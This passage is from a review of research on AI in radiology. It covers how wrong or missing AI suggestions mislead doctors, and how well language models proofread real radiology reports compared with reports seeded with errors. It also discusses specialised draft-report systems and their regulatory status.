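Missing advice can also mislead doctors. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a July 2026 experiment with a commercial program that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The program is not a language model, but the readers' task was similar. For cancers that the program failed to mark, ten readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the program to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less intently. But on normal mammograms that the program had wrongly marked, specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

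Readers can examine and reject a wrong mark, but they have no reason to look again when a mark is missing. A language model's mistaken "no acute abnormality" may be harder to correct for the same reason, though nobody has tested this with the same cases.

Doctors trained to use AI still seem to be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician describes a trial, not specific to imaging, of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases, but the researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice given to roughly half of them. Those physicians scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the harm.

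### Why explanations can both help and mislead

In the Munich-led experiment on explanation formats, arguments helped on average across all cases. In the Seoul experiment, persuasive arguments led readers to accept mistakes, but this result concerns only the cases where the model was wrong, so the two findings are compatible. GPT-4's step-by-step arguments were right in 16 of 20 cases, so arguments that made every suggestion more convincing would have helped four times as often as they could have hurt.

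The balance depends on the model's accuracy. The next table applies the Seoul odds ratios to 100 cases, again assuming that readers given weak rationales would reject 20% of correct suggestions and accept 30% of wrong ones.

| Model's accuracy | Extra right suggestions accepted with better rationales | Extra wrong suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 76% | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 27% | 0.9 | 9.0 |

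With these numbers, better rationales help if the model is right in 90% of cases, make little difference at 76% (GPT-5's accuracy) and do serious harm at 27% (GPT-4o's). The table somewhat overstates the harm, because some readers who accept a wrong suggestion would have been wrong anyway. It also leaves out readers' expertise, which makes the overall effect of better rationales more favourable.

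A more accurate model therefore makes explanations safer on average, but it doesn't make an individual wrong explanation easier to recognise. RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* describes a similar pattern for advice that points to a specific area of an X-ray. Physicians were right 92.8% of the time when such advice was correct and 23.6% when it was wrong. More reasoning from the same model doesn't necessarily help either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a 2025 study outside imaging, adding step-by-step reasoning did not undo the harm done by biased answers.

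A common proposal is for doctors to record their own diagnosis before they see the model's. RT Medical recommends this because confident readers accepted fewer wrong suggestions. But the Seoul readers had all answered alone first, and four of five still accepted the wrong tumour. Committing to a diagnosis first may also make doctors resist good advice as well as bad. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy mainly when doctors saw them before forming a view.

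### What changes outside the laboratory

Participants in these experiments could usually take their time. Spitzer and colleagues set no time limit, and the Ankara residents filled in an anonymous online form. A radiologist with a long list of unread scans has less time to check a model's argument and is probably more tempted to accept it.

Doctors in an experiment could rely on a model either more or less than they would at work, because less is at stake. A radiologist who signs a report is accountable for it, whereas a wrong answer in an experiment harms nobody. Participants may check less carefully than they would at work, but they may also be more willing to overrule the model, because they don't have to justify the decision if the model turns out to be right.

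The experiments also contained far more wrong advice than a hospital would tolerate from a tool in daily use. The mammography program, for instance, missed 14 of the 40 cancers in its test set. If errors are rare, doctors may get used to accepting suggestions and become worse at noticing mistakes, much as Dratsch and colleagues' readers did after only ten correct suggestions. But over months of use, doctors could also learn where a particular model tends to fail. An experiment with one or two sessions can't show which effect is stronger.

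Long-term use could also affect doctors' expertise. Senior residents in Ankara were able to resist wrong estimates because they had learned to assess breast lesions. Their junior colleagues may learn this less well if a model always offers an answer. In an editorial on the mammography experiment, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna called for research on how automation bias affects residents' learning, according to AuntMinnie.

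## Evidence from hospitals: real reports and daily work

When researchers test models on reports with planted errors, at least half of the reports usually contain one. Far fewer hospital reports contain errors, perhaps closer to one in a hundred, so a model that proofreads well in a test can be almost unusable in daily work.

### How rare errors produce false alarms

Suppose a hospital runs 10,000 reports through a checker with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and 1% of the reports contain an error. The checker correctly flags 90 of the 100 reports with errors. It also wrongly flags 10% of the 9,900 correct reports, or 990 reports. A radiologist who reviews all 1,080 flagged reports will find a real error in only 90 of them, a positive predictive value of 8%.

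The next table shows the same checker on 10,000 reports with different shares of errors.

| Reports with an error | Errors found | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 15% | 1,350 | 850 | 61% |
| 5% | 450 | 950 | 32% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8% |

When errors are this rare, higher sensitivity hardly improves the positive predictive value, which would still be only 9% if the checker found all 100 errors. Raising the specificity to 99% would cut the false alarms to 99 and raise the positive predictive value to 48%.

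Results on real reports can be as poor as those in the last row. Kim and colleagues, who built the proofreading system from o3 and GPT-4.1-nano, cite an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 checked 10,000 real reports. Its positive predictive value was 6%, or about 15 false alarms for each real error found. They warn that radiologists who get so many false alarms may start to ignore every alert.

### Filtering the alarms in three steps

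Kim and colleagues designed their system to reduce this problem. They tested it on 1,000 unaltered reports from a public US hospital database, 250 each for X-ray, ultrasound, CT and MRI. They excluded reports that doctors had already marked as erroneous, so any remaining errors were unrecorded.

The system works in three steps:

1. GPT-4.1-nano, a small and cheap model, extracts the findings and impression and drops the rest, such as the header and clinical history.
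2. o3 lists every possible error in the extracted text.
3. o3 rechecks each possible error in a separate prompt and discards those that would be acceptable in ordinary practice.

The researchers compared this with two simpler versions.

| Version | True errors found | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 alone, one prompt | 12 | 179 | 6.3% |
| Extraction, then one prompt | 13 | 151 | 7.9% |
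| All three steps | 14 | 74 | 15.9% |

The extraction step prevents false alarms about the header. In one report, the header had "chest removal" where the text below had "chest tube removal", and o3 treated the missing word as a medical contradiction. The final step removes false alarms that come from comparing unrelated findings. One report described the large blood vessels in the chest as normal and a vein in the abdomen as compressed. Both statements could be true, but the two simpler versions flagged them as inconsistent.

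The remaining false alarms were harder to filter out. Of the 30 sampled, 16 were objections to acceptable wording, 13 were claims of a contradiction that the text didn't support, and one came from the extraction step.

If a radiologist spends one minute on each alarm, the three-step system needs about 6 minutes of checking per true error, compared with 16 minutes for o3 alone. At the pay rate the researchers assumed, that is about $30 of a radiologist's time per error, while the models cost less than $6 for all 1,000 reports. The time saved may be smaller in practice, because the remaining alarms probably take longer to judge.

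The 15.9% is probably too low, because the researchers counted spelling mistakes as false alarms, along with any suspected error they couldn't confirm without the images. But they reviewed only the flagged reports, so the number of errors the system missed is unknown. Replacing o3 with the smaller o4-mini lowered the positive predictive value to 8.1%. Kim and colleagues think even the best version raises too many alarms for a busy department.

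### The same models on artificial and real errors

In *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies by Enhancing the Traditional Approach*, Weng, Chou and colleagues (2025) measured how much an artificial test can overstate a model's performance. They used X-ray reports from three branches of a Taiwanese hospital and looked only for laterality errors. A radiologist created the artificial set by swapping one "left" or "right" in each of 889 correct reports and combining the altered reports with the originals. The real set had 1,804 reports, only 18 of which had a laterality error.

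GPT-4o's sensitivity was 95% on the artificial set and 89% on the real one. Its positive predictive value fell much further, from 98% to 22%, mostly because real errors are rare. The share of correct reports it wrongly flagged rose modestly, from 2.0% to 3.2%. If it had performed as well on the real reports as on the artificial ones, its positive predictive value would have been only about 32%.

The researchers also tried using GPT-4o only to extract each body part and side from the report in standard wording. An ordinary program then compared these with the X-rays the doctor had ordered. If a doctor orders X-rays of the chest and left shoulder, for example, a fracture of the right collarbone makes sense in the chest findings, because a chest X-ray shows both collarbones, but not in the left shoulder findings. A program that only searched for the word "right" couldn't distinguish these two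 cases.

| Method | Errors found, of 18 | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 16 | 57 | 22% |
| GPT-4o extracts, program checks | 16 | 7 | 70% |
| Program alone, adapted to local writing habits | 14 | 2 | 88% |

The combination found as many errors as GPT-4o alone, with about an eighth of the false alarms. As in the O-RADS study, the model did better when it only had to extract facts. The program without GPT-4o had the fewest false alarms, but a radiologist had adapted it by hand to individual colleagues' writing, so it might not work elsewhere. With only 18 errors, the difference between finding 14 and 16 could be due to chance.

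Nearly half of GPT-4o's wrong answers on the set of real reports came from treating legitimate wording, such as describing both sides together, as an error. In nine cases its reasoning was inconsistent. For example, it wrote that there was no laterality error but flagged the report anyway.

*Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, which tested DeepSeek-R1, shows a smaller drop. Its first three stages used mostly planted errors. In the fourth, DeepSeek-R1 checked 800 real reports and flagged 207, of which 117 had a true error. The model's positive predictive value was 57%, compared with 92% in the planted-error test, where half of the reports had errors. False alarms rose from 5% of all reports to 11%.

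The researchers judged that 17 of the 90 false alarms could still have improved the report, for example by adding a compressed nerve root that the impression had left out. The most serious false alarms were suggestions to add unimportant observations, and none involved invented findings.

The 117 errors mean that at least 15% of the emergency reports contained an error, about ten times the rate that Kim and colleagues found. One reason is that the emergency study counted spelling mistakes. Another may be that the reports were drafts, which would contain more errors because a senior doctor hadn't checked them, but the paper describes them as "unverified" in one place and "verified" in another. Neither study counted the errors that the model missed.

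### What counts as an error

The best result on unaltered reports comes from *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*. Two senior radiologists labelled 95,582 reports that a hospital in Kunming, China, produced between March and May 2025, and found at least one error in 4.6% of them. Qwen3, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, detected 99% of the reports with errors, and 90% of the reports it flagged contained errors.

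The higher share of errors explains only part of the difference from Kim and colleagues' positive predictive value of 15.9%. Qwen3 must have wrongly flagged about 0.5% of the correct reports, whereas Kim and colleagues' three-step system flagged about 7.5%. At its lower false-alarm rate, Qwen3 would have a positive predictive value of about 70% on reports like Kim and colleagues'.

Much of the remaining gap may come from differences in what counted as an error. The Kunming radiologists counted misspellings, wrong numbering and ambiguous punctuation, which are easy to recognise and which Kim and colleagues would have treated as false alarms. Nearly all the numbering, unit and punctuation errors that Qwen3 flagged were real, compared with 83% of the omissions and 75% of the contradictions between findings and impression. Omissions and contradictions are more likely to affect a patient's care.

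Before the two radiologists settled their differences, their agreement on which reports contained an error was 79%. Qwen3 matched their final labels more closely than the radiologists had initially matched each other.

The researchers compared five models, including GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 10,000 of the reports and chose Qwen3 because it had the highest accuracy, 96%. That choice is open to doubt because a program that never raised an alarm would have scored about 95%. The 96% is also hard to reconcile with the results on the full collection, which imply an accuracy above 99%, unless the researchers calculated the two figures differently.

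Qwen3 also did well on 44,839 reports from a second hospital, with a balanced accuracy of 94% across error types. It was weakest on spine reports at both hospitals, perhaps because radiologists describe wear in the spine in so many ways. Both hospitals belong to the same university and the same two radiologists labelled the reports, so the second hospital is only a modest test of how well the results would hold elsewhere.

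Another way to study real errors is to start with reports that radiologists later corrected. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, collected 4,480 of these from a hospital in Wenzhou. They excluded misdiagnoses, disputed reports and errors that could not be confirmed without the images, which left 1,363 reports.

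DeepSeek-R1 found 89% of the errors in the main test set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 85% and GPT-4 found 65%. DeepSeek-R1 may have had an advantage, because the researchers used it to suggest possible errors while labelling the reports. A senior radiologist made the final decisions, but an error that only DeepSeek-R1 had flagged could still have entered the answer key, and the model would probably find it again.

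The exclusions matter more because if DeepSeek-R1 found the error in 89% of the remaining reports and in none of the excluded ones, it would have caught a problem in only about 27% of all corrected reports. This is a rough estimate, since some excluded reports may also have contained errors visible in the text. But the excluded misdiagnoses are probably among the most harmful errors, and a text-only checker often cannot detect them.

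Zhou and colleagues also compared the models with human readers on 200 reports, half of them correct. DeepSeek-R1 found 83% of the errors and wrongly flagged 3% of the correct reports. Radiologists found about 79% of the errors, doctors from other specialties 66%, and readers who weren't doctors 38%. Patients proofreading their own reports would probably miss most errors too, so a model could help them more than it helps radiologists.

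All five proofreading studies were retrospective. The researchers ran the models on stored reports, so no radiologist changed a report because of an alarm before it reached the patient's doctor. In practice, radiologists might ignore the alarms, or write less carefully if they knew software would check their work. Zhou and colleagues call for prospective studies, which would follow the use of a model as it happens, before hospitals adopt these checkers routinely.

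### Drafting reports from images

There is prospective evidence for a different use, drafting reports from images for a radiologist to correct. Most of it concerns specialised products that companies or hospitals have trained on large numbers of scans and reports, so their results don't apply to general-purpose chatbots.

Northwestern University in Chicago introduced a specialised model that drafts X-ray reports and measured its effect on daily work. Morton's *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting* says that radiologists completed reports 15.5% more efficiently, with no loss of accuracy. The model also flagged cases of unexpected pneumothorax. RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays* describes what seems to be the same study and gives average times of 189 seconds without drafts and 160 seconds with them. At that rate, a radiologist who reads 100 X-rays in a day would save about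 48 minutes. The study didn't randomly assign which X-rays were read with drafts, so other differences may have contributed to the saving.

A model's draft report saves time only if it needs little correction, so researchers often ask radiologists whether they would accept one, sometimes mixing in reports by other radiologists for comparison. In an early test, four radiologists judged drafts from a specialised model and from GPT-4V, according to AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model shows promise in chest x-ray study*. Two later tests included Harrison.Rad 1, a specialised model made by Harrison.ai. In the more recent one, published in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* in 2026, radiologists at Stanford and Mass General Brigham judged four systems' drafts for 212 chest X-rays. The figures for both later tests come from *Domain Beats Generalist Where It Counts* by Seah, Harrison.ai's chief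 medical officer, so they are the company's own account.

| Test | Who or what wrote the reports | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Early test | Radiologists | 73.3% |
| Early test | Specialised model | 70.5% |
| Early test | GPT-4V (general-purpose) | 29.6% |
| 2025 challenge with 113 radiologists | Radiologists | 79.6% |
| 2025 challenge with 113 radiologists | Harrison.Rad 1 (specialised) | 65.4% |
| 2026 *AJR* study | Harrison.Rad 1 (specialised) | Up to 75.5% |
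| 2026 *AJR* study | The other three systems | 16–57% |

Radiologists accepted only 73 to 80% of reports by other radiologists, so good drafts can't be expected to be accepted nearly 100% of the time. The best specialised models come fairly close to the radiologists' rate.

Acceptance also depends on how much editing the radiologist is willing to do. ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026) describes a specialised system whose drafts were acceptable by the usual standard in 88.4% of cases, a rate similar to that of radiologists' reports. The drafts were acceptable without revision less often than radiologists' reports were. They were also more sensitive but less specific than those reports for abnormalities that needed referral, so a radiologist would have to remove more false findings. Most of the chest radiologists surveyed did not consider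 the drafts reliable enough to replace their own reports.

Eun Kyoung Hong, a chest radiologist at Stanford, compared draft reports from four systems, one of them a general-purpose model. Across the systems, acceptance rates ranged from 28 to 67%, and 5 to 55% of drafts contained hallucinations, such as a reference to an earlier scan that never took place. A hospital's choice of system would therefore matter a great deal. Hong told RSNA that correcting a draft can take as much work as writing a report from scratch. The study may be an earlier version of the *AJR* comparison, which also involved Stanford, though the figures differ.

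Evidence comparing newer general-purpose models with specialised ones is weak. Harrison.ai tested its newer model, Harrison.Rad 1.5, on mock examinations based on part of the UK's radiology fellowship examination. The model's median score was 86.5, and the pass mark was 73.2. GPT-5.4, the best of the general-purpose models tested, scored 44. The company ran the test itself and hasn't released the questions, and Seah acknowledges that the result needs outside scrutiny. Still, GPT-5.4 is much newer than GPT-4V, and the size of the gap suggests that strong results from specialised models are not a reason to expect more of a chatbot.

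### Fewer errors with drafts

The largest study of drafting examined First Read, a specialised product from Aidoc that drafts reports for CT scans and chest X-rays. Aidoc released the results on November 30, 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). Independent specialists reviewed reports on more than 20,000 cases without knowing which radiologists had used a draft.

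Yesil (2026), in *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors*, reports that clinically significant discrepancies were 45% less common with First Read for CT scans and 31% less common for chest X-rays. These are relative reductions, so the benefit depends on how common such discrepancies were without First Read. For example, a 45% reduction would prevent 9 discrepancies per 1,000 CT reports if 20 reports would otherwise have had one, but only about 2 if 5 would have.

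These results are encouraging because they come from the final reports, which radiologists completed with the drafts' help. In the advice experiments, wrong suggestions often misled doctors. Some of First Read's drafts were presumably wrong too, but if the study's comparison was fair, the good drafts prevented more errors than the bad ones caused. This doesn't show that GPT or Claude would help in the same way, because their drafts might contain more mistakes.

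### General-purpose models as writers of impressions

A general-purpose model can also work from text, writing the impression from the radiologist's findings. Allen, Balagopal and colleagues (2026) compared radiologists' original impressions for 200 CT reports on cancer patients with those from a specialised model and a general-purpose model. The reviewers didn't know the source of each impression.

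The general-purpose model was GPT-4.1, according to TechTarget. Andrew Del Gaizo, one of the researchers, told the outlet that general-purpose models left radiologists with more editing, while the specialised model wrote more concisely. Del Gaizo and several other researchers on the study work for Rad AI, which develops specialised radiology models, so they have an interest in this conclusion. GPT-4.1 was also about a year old when the study appeared. But the finding is plausible, since models also tended to write too much when simplifying reports for patients.

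### Regulatory status

Some of the most promising drafting tools are not yet approved for routine care. Aidoc describes First Read as investigational. Harrison.ai says that both versions of Harrison.Rad are for research only and that regulators haven't cleared them for clinical use. In several markets, the company is seeking clearance for medical devices that use its models.

Regulatory clearance normally covers a particular product for a stated purpose. If regulators cleared a device built on Harrison.Rad, that would not show whether uploading the same X-ray to ChatGPT is safe. The 2026 review *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* warns that benchmark scores alone can't establish that a model is useful, safe or ready for regulators.

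Many radiologists also want a person to remain responsible for the report. In an informal RSNA poll, 68% of respondents agreed that AI isn't yet good enough to interpret chest X-rays entirely on its own. Hong points out that a model can't take legal responsibility for a missed finding.

### The missing trials

None of these hospital studies measured whether using a model improved patients' health, and there appears to be no published trial that tests this for general-purpose models and medical imaging. The Munich trial of simplified CT reports was prospective and used a general-purpose model, but it measured how well patients felt they understood their results. RadM-Bench took its routine cases from a hospital but used stored scans, and the models had no effect on anyone's care.

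A trial of proofreading would have to be large, because few reports contain an error and few of those errors harm a patient. Suppose that 1.4% of reports contain a detectable error, as Kim and colleagues found, and that one in ten of these errors causes harm (an invented figure). Then 1.4 in every 1,000 reports would lead to harm. If a model halved this rate, researchers would need about 34,000 reports with the model and 34,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The first Kunming hospital supplied more than 95,000 reports from three months, so a large hospital could run such a trial within a few months, though tracing harm to individual patients would take longer.
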